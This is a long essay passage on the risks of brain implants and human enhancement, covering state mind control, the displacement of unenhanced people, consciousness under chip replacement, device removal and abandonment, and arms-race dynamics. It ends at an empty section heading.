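Small changes in the estimates also change the total a lot. Halving each of the first three cautious estimates cuts it to about 0.1%, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war. Rafferty was moderately confident that his answer was right to within a factor of ten, which is a fair description of its uncertainty.

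### What present devices can read and write

Today's devices are a long way from the first step, reading what someone thinks. The speech decoder used by the man with ALS learned from his own attempts to speak, and an unwilling wearer could refuse to train it. Some private speech may still be readable. In 2025 a team at Stanford reported that silent, imagined speech produces signals in the same part of the brain as attempted speech, and that a decoder could pick up some of it even when nobody had asked the participant to imagine words. Detecting an opinion that the person isn't putting into words is harder than decoding a silent sentence.

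The commenter from Oxford gave a reason to expect this gap to last. Researchers can calibrate a device for vision because they know what picture the eye is receiving, and the early stages of vision are fairly similar in different people. But each person's brain develops its own way of representing complex ideas, so a government might have to train its software separately on every citizen. Neuralink transferred a model from one participant to another, which suggests that some decoding carries over quite well, but both participants wanted the decoding to work. Another commenter suggested that people might learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the software didn't detect.

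Punishment and reward are closer to what stimulators can do. Stimulation has made patients euphoric and can also cause unpleasant feelings. Two of the experiments that Rafferty cites on reward and aversion used mice whose brain cells scientists had genetically altered to respond to light, which is different from using electrodes in a human implant. Still, a crude device could hurt someone whenever a camera detected them at a protest. Dictatorships can already punish people for protesting, so the new power would be punishing people for their thoughts, which the government would first need to read.

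Removing dissent would take much finer control. Stimulation gave one patient a liking for Johnny Cash, but nobody chose that preference or knew how to produce it. No device can make someone loyal to a particular leader. A government might instead try to make its people generally content, which would take less precision. But doing this to a fifth of a country of 50 million would require ten million brain operations, dozens of times the number of people worldwide who have ever had deep brain stimulators.

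The government Rafferty describes would also need a single device that could both read and stimulate the brain well. In the 2020 survey, Neuralink's design had 3,072 channels for reading and none for stimulation, while a Medtronic stimulator had four of each. As one commenter pointed out, the argument depends on cheap, precise, two-way interfaces, and regulators might restrict such implants to patients.

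### Other uses of the same technology

The Oxford commenter also suggested that free countries might use the same technology to stay free. For example, generals could swear to defend the constitution while a reliable interface checked that they meant it. In the simple model, this would lower the 1% chance of collapse, and if that chance reached zero, no more countries would fall. Leaders could also use such an interface to prove that they had no secret weapons programme. But the commenter thought that Rafferty's 5% for worldwide spread might be too low, because one large dictatorship could dominate by outgrowing its rivals without conquering them.

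These replies depend on the interface giving accurate results. A general who controlled the technicians could fake those results, and citizens would have to trust a machine that few of them could inspect.

Rafferty considered several defences, including bans on non-medical interfaces and a social stigma against them. He suggested that an electromagnetic pulse could disable the implants and free the people who have them, but a pulse that strong could also damage pacemakers and hospital equipment. He also suggested freeing people by hacking their implants, which would rely on the same kinds of flaws that security rules require manufacturers to fix.

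### Rules on devices and neural data

The FDA has advised manufacturers on cybersecurity since 2014, but its advice became enforceable only after Congress passed a law at the end of 2022. A company that applies to sell a new device must now submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The list can show which products contain the same flawed component, which helps against common-mode failures. But many devices in use entered the market under the earlier rules, and high-risk devices are typically built to last 10 to 30 years.

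Schroder and colleagues write that the European Union puts medical brain-computer interfaces that stimulate the brain in its highest risk class, and those that only monitor it in a lower one. An interface with no medical purpose can come under general consumer safety law instead, so a device sold purely for enhancement might face less demanding checks than the same device sold as treatment.

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addressed state control more directly in November 2025, when they adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The Recommendation says governments should make sure nobody uses neurotechnology for social control, to enforce political conformity or to monitor mental states unlawfully. It also rejects any coercion to use the technology and calls for common cybersecurity standards. Its protections extend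 to information such as eye movements and heart rate when someone uses it to infer a mental state, because a government could collect that information without implanting anything. But the Recommendation is not legally binding, as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out, so a government that wanted to police thought could ignore it.

Some binding laws protect neural data, meaning information from measurements of the nervous system. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own measures in 2025, with Connecticut's taking effect in July 2026. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 proposed a federal study of the subject.

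The Colorado and California laws mainly restrict businesses, whereas Rafferty's argument is about governments. He also expected countries to weaken such protections in a crisis. Even so, limits on companies could make a later dictatorship harder to establish. A government could take over implants that people already had much more easily than it could operate on millions of citizens. It would have less to take over if those implants had fixed limits on stimulation, connected to a network only when the wearer allowed it, and kept no lasting record of brain signals.

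## How enhanced people or their machines could displace humans

A dictator who ruled through brain implants would still be human, and so would his subjects, but some writers expect enhancement to displace ordinary humans altogether. Warwick fears that enhanced people might push them aside. One enhanced person might learn enough to kill everybody, enhanced or not. Or, without any attack, people might replace so much of their own brains that nobody conscious was left.

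### Warwick's cow

In *Homo Technologicus*, Warwick argues that someone whose brain was part machine would think on a different basis from other people and come to hold values centred on people like themselves. They would also have far greater intellectual powers, including extra memory, fast mathematics, new senses and the ability to communicate by thought alone. He concludes that they would ignore what ordinary humans wanted. If a cow walked into a room full of people and mooed, he says, they would not do as she wished but would remove her, and somebody would soon kill her. He expects the same to happen to a human who walks into a room full of enhanced people and objects to what they are doing.

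Greater power and different values aren't enough to show that enhanced people would kill ordinary ones. Adults are much more powerful than babies and want very different things, but most adults look after babies. People kill cows for beef and leather, not because cows are less intelligent. Warwick doesn't say what enhanced people would gain by killing ordinary ones.

His comparison of ordinary humans to chimpanzees works better. Few people wish chimpanzees harm, yet chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Enhanced people who were merely indifferent could do similar harm if they wanted land or electricity that ordinary people needed.

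Machine enhancement differs from Warwick's animal examples because enhanced people would have close ties to ordinary humans. Children don't inherit implants, so two enhanced parents would have a baby who was, by Warwick's definition, *Homo sapiens*. Many of their other relatives and friends would be ordinary humans too. Unlike animals, ordinary people could also argue, trade and vote, and at first they would be in the majority. These differences don't guarantee good treatment, since slaveholders in the American South sometimes kept their own children as slaves.

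Ordinary people could also lose power without violence. In *Human Enhancement Technologies and Our Merger with Machines*, Barfield and Blodgett-Ford (2021) summarise Blodgett-Ford's argument that unenhanced people might lose the vote if certain enhancements became common among voters. This would require only a change in the election rules, and it would be closer to a loss of control than to extinction.

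All of this assumes a large gap in ability, which today's brain implants don't create.

### A treaty to protect the species

The lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) had made a similar prediction about genetic engineering in *Protecting the Endangered Human*. They argued that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children, and that success would produce a new species or subspecies. Its members would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and ordinary people might attack first while they still could.

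Each side might attack out of fear of the other, even if neither wanted anything the other had. Warwick's argument lacks this motive. But the fear would be strongest if the two groups were permanently separate, as they might be if the difference were genetic. With machine enhancement, an ordinary person could join the enhanced by having an operation, if they could afford it and the enhanced allowed it.

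The lawyers proposed a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm with deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics, and they could not opt out of individual articles. The lawyers wanted to require anyone planning to alter the species to get the law changed first. They thought only a body representing everyone on Earth should make such a decision.

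The treaty would not cover machines. The lawyers wrote in the preamble that nobody has the right to carry out "species-altering procedures", a phrase that could perhaps include implants. But both of the specific bans concern pregnancies, so Warwick's electrodes would be legal. So would the nanodevice that Goldstein imagined lodging in an egg cell, because it would alter no genes and nobody would have put it there on purpose.

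Extending the treaty to machines would be difficult. Starting a pregnancy with an altered embryo is a definite event that inspectors can look for in clinics. But the same implant can serve as treatment or enhancement, so a ban on enhancement would require inspectors to check what each implant was doing, possibly for years after the operation.

Governments have struggled to agree even about cloning. France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban human cloning, but in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend discussion for about two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In February 2005 the committee backed a nonbinding declaration. McCook reports in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that one diplomat called its wording intentionally ambiguous.

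### Whether enhanced people would count for more

Most people think a human life matters more than a cow's. If enhanced people stood as far above ordinary humans as humans do above cows, they might be right to put their own interests first. Philosophers call this a question of moral status, meaning how much protection a being deserves for its own sake.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than an ordinary person has. He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer for what they do has crossed it, and everyone above it has the same status. On this view, enhanced people might be cleverer than us, and even morally better, without having a stronger right to live.

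Another philosopher, Nicholas Agar, disagrees in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* He argues that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible. He calls them post-persons, and thinks people should avoid even the risk of creating them. His argument is partly inductive, since moral status seems to rise from stones to mice to people and he sees no good reason to assume it stops there. We might be unable to describe the next level, just as a mouse can't describe what makes somebody a person. If post-persons existed, it might be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their benefit, much as many people think it permissible to kill mice in medical research.

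The induction is fairly weak because it has so few steps, and Buchanan can explain why there would be no more. If what matters is being able to answer for one's actions, an implant that adds memory or a sense of ultrasound doesn't add anything relevant. But Agar doesn't need to be certain, since he is arguing against taking a risk.

Knowing whether enhanced people would have higher moral status wouldn't let us predict how they would behave. People have massacred others of equal moral status throughout history, and a being of higher status might be very kind. Buchanan's argument would restrain enhanced people only if they accepted it. If they accepted Agar's, they would be more dangerous because they could harm ordinary people with a clear conscience.

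### More people able to kill everyone

Enhanced people could also endanger everyone without any conflict with unenhanced people. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement, by drugs, genes or implants, could speed up science, which would give more people the means of mass killing. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to use them, but in a population of billions that is still a lot of people.

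Suppose that each person able to build a doomsday weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. If N people can build one, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them uses it that year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

The chance is 0.1% with 1,000 such people, about 10% with 100,000, and 63% with a million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but the calculation shows how the danger can grow even if enhanced people are no worse than the rest of us.

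Enhanced people might also do much good, so the argument depends partly on whether it is easier to harm people than to help them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that it is. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever have the chance to save as many. Staying alive depends on many conditions, and a killer has to remove only one of them. The World Health Organization took ten years to eradicate smallpox, which had killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu think that attackers who released a modified smallpox virus at every major airport could kill at least that many people much more quickly.

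John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called Persson and Savulescu's pessimism close to paranoia. He argued that someone who killed a would-be destroyer of the world would save it as quickly as the destroyer could have ended it. Persson and Savulescu replied that the rescue would last only until the next attempt, and that a destroyer has to succeed only once.

They proposed reducing the danger through biological moral enhancement, which would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. Harris thought they wanted to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready. They denied this, arguing that scientists might need cognitive enhancement to work out how to make people more moral.

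Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had already raised this difficulty and argued that they undervalued the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount. Fenton replied that the prize is small only for people who already live well, and could be very large for someone with a serious disease or failing crops. She added that not enhancing people might itself lead to extinction. Her example was climate change, which she thought people would almost certainly fail to solve without cognitive enhancement.

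That example is not very convincing, because engineers without enhanced brains have already made solar and wind power cheap, and many of the remaining obstacles are political. An asteroid or a natural epidemic would be a better example, and Persson and Savulescu accept that enhancement could help against both. But Fenton's general point is sound, because the cleverer people would include those who design vaccines as well as those who design viruses. Whether the world became safer would depend on which group gained more, which neither paper estimates.

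In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese later proposed that people should accept moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement. Anyone who received cognitive enhancement would then already have had the moral treatment, but that treatment would have to work extremely well. In the example above, if it made each of a million people ten times less likely to use the weapon, the chance that somebody did so would still be about 10% a year. The people most likely to use the weapon would have the most reason to avoid the treatment. Fenton writes that Persson and Savulescu favoured making moral enhancement compulsory. If governments did that with brain implants, they would gain something very like the tool for controlling people that Rafferty feared.

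Brain implants may be a minor part of this problem, because someone with a capable AI system on a laptop can already get expert help without surgery.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

People might also disappear without weapons or war. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Horgan interviewed the philosopher Susan Schneider, who imagines a shop in 2040 called the Center for Mind Design that sells brain enhancements. One of its products, Merge, moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

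Schneider asks what would happen if microchips could not support consciousness, meaning the felt quality of experiences such as smelling coffee. Suppose a woman buys Merge. The shop replaces the part of her brain that handles vision, then the parts that handle memory, language and planning. Each replacement sends the same signals to the rest of her brain as the tissue did, so her behaviour stays the same. She goes to work, laughs at her friends' jokes and tells them how pleased she is with Merge. But she consciously experiences less and less of this, and by the end of the five years she is not conscious at all. If everybody bought Merge, there could be no conscious humans left, even though people would still behave much as they do now.

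In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) recommends waiting to see, because nobody knows whether chips, or anything else other than living tissue, can support consciousness. She also worries that, even if chips can, the self may depend on a working brain. A person who replaced too much of hers would then die, and the conscious being that carried on in her place would be somebody else.

She suggests that brain chips could help to settle the question of consciousness. If doctors put a chip into a part of the brain that underlies conscious experience, and the patient noticed no loss, that would be some reason to think the chip's material could support consciousness. The test could expose a bad chip if the patient noticed that something was missing. But if a chip copied the tissue's signals perfectly, the patient would say that everything was fine, like the teacher with the stimulator, whether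 or not the experience had gone.

Existing implants provide little evidence either way. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and its users consciously hear. But it replaces cells in the ear, and the living brain still does the hearing.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists think a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a person wince, complain and pull away. If they are right, chips organised like a brain would feel pain too, and the woman who bought Merge would still have a mind.

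In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers supported a similar conclusion by imagining a patient whose brain is replaced neuron by neuron. If her experience faded along the way, at some stage she would see only a dull pink but sincerely report a bright red, although nothing was wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers found this very implausible, and concluded that her experience probably wouldn't fade. The argument is good but not a proof, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind after brain damage, for example, insist that they can still see. But the imagined patient's brain, unlike theirs, would still be working normally.

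The reply also applies only to replacements that preserve the right organisation. A company might find it cheaper to sell a language service that worked nothing like the brain's language areas, and customers might prefer it if it was faster. A functionalist who accepted every neuron-by-neuron replacement could still worry about this service.

### Minds that hand over their functions

Bostrom explores a related danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines future minds that run as software and compete for work, and he assumes that such minds could be conscious. A mind that needs to do its accounts might buy time on a specialised arithmetic program instead of keeping its own ability to do arithmetic. It might then do the same with language, and eventually with planning and decisions.

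If minds that outsource more of their functions do better work for less money, they can afford to make more copies of themselves. If these outsourcers start out equal in number to complete minds, which keep all their functions, and their population grows 1% a year faster, there will be nearly three outsourcers for every complete mind after 100 years and about 145 after 500. Without anyone attacking anyone, the result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy of specialised programs trading with one another, with no one left whose life could go well or badly.

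Schneider's argument about consciousness and Bostrom's scenario depend on different assumptions. Hers assumes that chips are the wrong material for consciousness, so a functionalist can reject it. His allows that computers can be conscious, but assumes that a mind can be divided into parts that no longer form a mind. It also assumes that the parts would be more efficient when separate, and that nobody would stop the competition. The efficiency assumption could be wrong, because evolution produced brains that combine their functions, which suggests that combining them is useful, at least for an animal that controls a single body. Bostrom presents the scenario as a possibility rather than a forecast.

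He thought the only remedy might be a worldwide authority that could control how such minds evolved, for instance by taxing the outsourcers and supporting the complete minds. An authority that powerful would bring back the danger of worldwide dictatorship.

People might also hand over functions without losing consciousness. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that people who are "wired in" to advanced AI systems will become parts of a planet-wide network, sending it information and responding to what it sends back. She thinks this has already happened or will happen within several years. People in such a network could still see and feel, but they might have little influence over its goals. In her account, a phone is enough to wire somebody in, so this danger doesn't depend on implants.

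### Whether the species would end

Biologists often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another. A brain implant does not create a new species under that definition, because people with implants can still have children with people without them.

Suppose every parent on Earth had their children's brains replaced at age ten. Ordinary human life would then be only a stage of childhood. The species would not be extinct in the biological sense, because *Homo sapiens* would still be born every day. But if Schneider's assumption about chips were true, no human over ten would be conscious.

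*Homo sapiens* would end in the biological sense only if births stopped. That could happen if people moved into computers and copied themselves instead of having children, but only if everyone took part. A few thousand people who refused, as some religious communities refuse much of modern technology today, could carry on the species. They would be safe only if those who had changed left them enough land and food, just as chimpanzees now depend on humans to leave them enough.

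### Who would count it as a loss

Annas and colleagues argue that membership of the human species is central to human rights, so any successor species would put those rights at risk. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed present human limits, tend to care more about what the successors would be like than about their species. James Hughes, who directed the World Transhumanist Association, proposed replacing "human" with "personhood" as the basis of citizenship, according to a critical essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society.

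The transhumanists have a strong case. If our successors thought, felt and loved as we do, lived longer and suffered less, and if everybody had freely chosen to change, it is hard to say who would have been harmed. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy when their children surpass them, and hardly anyone regrets that earlier human species evolved into ours. A standard of personhood would also protect people who refused enhancement, since they would be persons too, and Warwick's enhanced people would have no right to treat ordinary humans like cows.

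The essay in The New Atlantis objects that transhumanists treat enhancement as a matter of individual choice and pay too little attention to what bad people might do with it. It also argues that the result could be terrible even if every device worked as intended. Bostrom's scenario supports the second point, because each mind makes a sensible choice, but together those choices produce a world with nobody in it. But Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, so not all transhumanists have overlooked the problem. Schneider, who also calls herself a transhumanist, would gladly accept many enhancements if she knew she would survive them, and for now she would stick to slow, biological ones.

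Most transhumanists would presumably agree with their critics that a world of unconscious successors would be a terrible loss, since nobody would be there to enjoy the longer lives and greater abilities. The two sides disagree about successors who are conscious but no longer human. It could be very hard to tell conscious successors from unconscious ones, because both would say they were happy.

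## Why the change might not be reversible

People could experiment with an enhancement more safely if they could always undo it. Nobody can undo extinction, but a species that was losing control of its future, or slowly being replaced, might still have time to change course. Five things could prevent that. Surgeons might be unable to remove the devices, or people might depend on them too heavily to give them up. Devices might copy themselves faster than anyone could remove them. Countries might be afraid to stop before their rivals did. The people deciding might have changed so much that they no longer wanted to go back.

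A change that is hard to reverse in one person can sometimes be reversed in a population. If surgeons stopped fitting artificial hips, for instance, nobody would have one after the current wearers died.

### Taking the part out

Tissue grows around an electrode, which makes it harder to remove than to insert. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from BrainGate, an American trial that put Utah electrode arrays into the brains of 14 paralysed people between 2004 and 2021. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues report in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (2023) that five participants chose to have their arrays removed when they left the trial. In all five, one of the thin membranes that cover the brain had grown over the array.

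Three of the removals went smoothly. In a fourth, a seven-millimetre piece of tissue, including a little of the brain's surface, came away with the array, though the woman went back to her usual activities the next day. In the fifth, a tougher membrane had stuck to the brain around the array, and the surgeon judged it unsafe to remove all of two fine wires. A scan afterwards showed a short curved line that could have been leftover wire or a calcium deposit. It caused no symptoms.

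So surgeons can remove these arrays, though perhaps not every piece. But the evidence comes from only five people, each of whom had one or two arrays for a few years. Nobody knows what removal would be like for someone who had had a dozen arrays for 40 years.

Surgeons remove deep brain stimulators more often, usually because something has gone wrong. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on taking devices out of the brain and spinal cord. Infection was the most common reason, reported in 67 of them. One study put the average cost of removing a deep brain stimulator at $12,729. At that price, removing ten million would cost about $127 billion. Rich countries could afford that over a decade, but they might have more trouble finding enough brain surgeons.

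Engineers can also design implants that are easier to remove. *Ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG recordings in ten epilepsy patients* describes electrodes placed under the skin of the head but outside the skull. The patients' median pain score was 4 when the electrode went in and 2 when it came out. The Chinese NEO implant rests on the brain's outer membrane, so removing it should disturb less tissue than removing an array of spikes. However, electrodes further from the neurons generally pick up less detail.

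In many cases, the implant could be switched off instead of removed. A stimulator without power sends no pulses, and a speech decoder transmits nothing when its radio is off. Difficult removal surgery makes the change irreversible only if the device can't be switched off or still does harm when it is off.

### Implants that outlive their support

Implants that stop working can harm their users, as people with the Argus II discovered. The device, made by Second Sight, sent images from a camera to electrodes on the retina and gave blind people a crude form of vision. According to Fierce Biotech, more than 350 people had received one, and the company began phasing it out in 2019 as it ran short of money. Upgrades and repairs then stopped.

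Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her retinal implant, which had worked for four years, beeped and shut down, according to an IEEE Spectrum investigation quoted in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) adds that a defunct implant could cause medical complications or interfere with an MRI scan, and that removing it could be painful or expensive. Another user, Ross Doerr, said in a recording played on Science Friday that the company had promised "lifetime support", which he had learned meant the lifetime of the company.

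Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, expect more patients to end up like this as models become obsolete and insurers fail to keep up. The group, which included two people with implants, proposed in 2024 that a company or clinic abandons a patient if it

- fails to explain the essentials when asking for consent
- stops reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime
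- ignores an immediate need that could make the device unsafe or useless.

A failed trial would not automatically count, since researchers sometimes have to stop a trial to protect the people in it.

The Argus users had the opposite problem from the one Goldstein and Warwick fear. They lost a machine ability they wanted to keep and were left with useless hardware. If most implants need regular support from a company, a society could end their use by letting that support lapse, though this would be cruel to people who had come to rely on them.

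### Depending on the device

Some people rely on a brain implant to stay alive. Vooijs and colleagues describe a few patients with Parkinson's disease whose symptoms returned so severely after surgeons removed their stimulators that they nearly died in intensive care. Two other patients had a similar crisis because they couldn't afford an emergency replacement.

A person can also depend on an implant without being in physical danger. In an Australian trial, surgeons gave 15 people with severe epilepsy an implant that warned them of seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity but did not stimulate it. Software learned each patient's patterns, and a handheld unit showed when a seizure was likely, so the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe.

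Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the patients. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control, and one mostly ignored it. A woman they call Patient 6 could now bake and bathe without fear. She said the device had become part of her and "with this device I found myself".

Then the trial ran out of money. Patient R, a woman in the trial who seems to be the same person, was so reluctant to lose her implant that she and her husband considered a second mortgage to keep it. She eventually had it removed, and said a period of mourning began when it was switched off. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) describe six years of interviews with one participant, who felt lasting distress at losing what the device had let her do. They thought it was the first reported case of its kind.

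Vooijs and colleagues write that Patient R consented to the removal of her implant, while Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, call the removal non-voluntary. Both descriptions may be fair, because by then her only alternative was to keep an implant that nobody would maintain. Her distress is understandable, but we can't tell from one patient how often removal causes such distress. Another patient in the same trial had found the implant unbearable while it was still working.

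Dependence could also develop in a whole profession. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to doctors' own skill when they use this AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a later review, the study followed 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

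Marcin Romańczyk, who worked on the study, said the result surprised him and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Rogelberg (2025). But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients in the second period might have been healthier, or something else might have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against assuming that AI alone was responsible.

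If the AI did cause the decline, occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. The doctors were still doing some procedures without AI, and those were the ones the study measured. But nothing in the study suggests that they couldn't have recovered their skill with training.

A whole population would find it much harder to recover if nobody was left to do the training. Suppose everyone had a memory implant from the age of five, and schools stopped teaching children to remember without one. After 80 years, hardly anyone would know how to run a hospital or a power station unaided. Babies would still be born with ordinary brains, so people could in principle relearn everything from books, but they might not learn enough before the power went out. Keeping some schools, hospitals and power stations running without implants would make this far less likely.

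Dependence on a technology can make a bad change permanent, but a change isn't bad just because nobody can reverse it. Roughly half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and giving it up would mean mass starvation, yet few people think fertiliser has ruined the species.

### Devices that copy faster than people remove them

If devices could copy themselves, people might be unable to get rid of them even if nobody wanted them. A simple equation, with rates invented for illustration, shows why:

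dN/dt = a + (g − r)N

*N* is the number of devices in people's bodies, *dN/dt* is how fast that number changes, and *a* is the number of new devices doctors implant each year. Each device makes an average of *g* copies a year, and *r* is the fraction of devices that leave people's bodies each year because surgeons remove them, the body clears them or the wearer dies.

Hip joints and present brain implants don't copy themselves, so g, the rate of copying, is zero. If doctors fit a million a year (a) and a tenth of those in use go out of use each year (r = 0.1), the number in use levels off at a/r, or ten million. If doctors then stop, the number falls by half about every seven years. But if g isn't zero, the number falls after doctors stop only if g is smaller than r.

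| Copies per device per year (g) | Fraction removed per year (r) | What happens after doctors stop implanting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Halves about every 7 years |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Halves about every 14 years |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Stays the same |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | Doubles about every 14 years |

In the last row, a device stays in a body for ten years and makes 1.5 copies in that time, on average, so each generation of devices is larger than the one before. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to predict whether an infection will spread. To stop the growth, people would have to remove devices faster or make them copy more slowly. A ban on new implants would not stop it.

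Removing the devices faster could be very difficult. A surgeon can take out an electrode array, but not a billion tiny devices scattered through the blood. The devices that Goldstein imagined lodging in egg and sperm cells would be even harder to remove. Slowing the copying looks more promising. If each device needed an artificial "vitamin" to copy itself, as some proposed safeguards for replicators require, a factory could bring the copying rate g down to zero by no longer making the vitamin.

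People can sometimes eradicate a replicator without any such safeguard, as they did with smallpox. The virus had spread for centuries, but vaccination left it with too few people to infect, and it died out. Smallpox was an unusually easy target, though, because it infected only humans and its victims had an obvious rash. A device that caused no symptoms, or that could also live in rats, would be much harder to eliminate.

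All of this remains hypothetical until a device can copy itself in a body. Even so, the spread of ordinary implants could be hard to stop. If people without implants fell behind people with them, each new wearer would give everyone else another reason to get one, so *a* in the equation would rise with *N*.

### Countries that are afraid to stop first

Countries could be under this pressure too. Since 1950, scholars of international relations have used the idea of a security dilemma, in which a country arms itself for protection, its neighbours feel threatened and arm themselves too, and everyone ends up less safe. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Daniel McIntosh (2010) expects the same to happen with technologies that make soldiers and scientists more capable. Each country is unsure what the others intend, so each has reason to "act as if the worst might happen".

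Suppose two countries, A and B, are deciding whether to give their soldiers brain implants. The table gives invented scores for how well each country does, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| A enhances | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if A holds back and B doesn't, A gets only 2. Let p be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. A's expected score is

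Holding back: 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p

Enhancing: 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p

Holding back is better for A only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will hold back too. If A is only 60% sure, it might enhance its soldiers even though it would prefer that nobody did.

The table also shows why it could be hard to go back. Once both countries have enhanced, each gets 4. Each would get 6 if they stopped together, but whichever stopped first would drop to 2 until the other followed. Bostrom's competing minds face a similar problem. If enhancing alone were worth 7 instead of 5, trust wouldn't help, because each country would do better by enhancing no matter what the other did.

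McIntosh thinks regulation is almost certain to fail because the same technologies have medical, commercial and military uses, they are likely to become cheap enough for small groups, and companies and countries both face pressure from competitors. He cites programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, including one that aimed to keep soldiers mentally sharp for up to seven days without sleep. He also wonders what an army would do with soldiers if it had suppressed their reluctance to kill and couldn't reverse the treatment before sending them home.

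He is convincing about the pressure but less so about the outcome. His article includes a timetable based on the judgments of people at conferences on these technologies. They expected crewless combat vehicles by 2020, and armies have used drones on a huge scale. They also expected the human body to be more durable, easier to repair and more resistant to ageing by 2025, which hasn't happened to any great extent. Armies can also gain an advantage without putting machines inside people. They can use drones, which don't require brain surgery and can be scrapped when better ones become available.

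Countries have also given up weapons. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them by the early 1990s. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. By 2023, countries had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared under the treaty banning such weapons. McIntosh himself accepts that the superpowers slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

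These cases are encouraging, but they have limits. South Africa disarmed when the threats around it were fading, and many generals doubted that biological weapons were much use in battle. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared Russia. Countries seem able to give up a weapon when they don't need it much or can check on each other, but they may take it back when they are frightened.

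Checking soldiers for brain implants would be difficult, because inspectors would have to persuade armies to let foreigners scan their troops, but it might be possible. A scan of the head reveals electrodes, and few soldiers on active duty have a medical need for them, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether each one was treatment or enhancement.

### How many people would accept an implant

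Governments and employers would also need people willing to have the surgery. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 20% of American adults said they would want a computer chip in the brain to help them process information faster and more accurately, and 78% said they would not. In a 2016 survey with a somewhat different question, Pew found 32% willing and 66% unwilling.

Even people who might benefit medically from a brain implant can be reluctant to get one. In the interviews behind *Co-designing an interactive artificial intelligent system with post-stroke patients and caregivers*, the idea scared most of the stroke patients and carers. Several patients had already had head surgery and didn't want any more. Two participants were willing because they felt they had nothing to lose, and one person would have agreed if doctors guaranteed that he would walk again. This was a small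 study of people with unusual medical histories, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

If these attitudes lasted, most people would remain unenhanced, and plenty of them could carry on without implants. But attitudes might change. Pew's respondents were imagining a product that didn't exist, and they might answer differently if their colleagues had one and were getting all the promotions. Even 20% of American adults is more than 50 million people, which could be enough to start such a race.

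About six in ten people in the 2022 survey said they would find brain chips more acceptable if wearers could turn the effects on and off. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to make implants reversible, or to claim they are.

### Coming to want what the device provides

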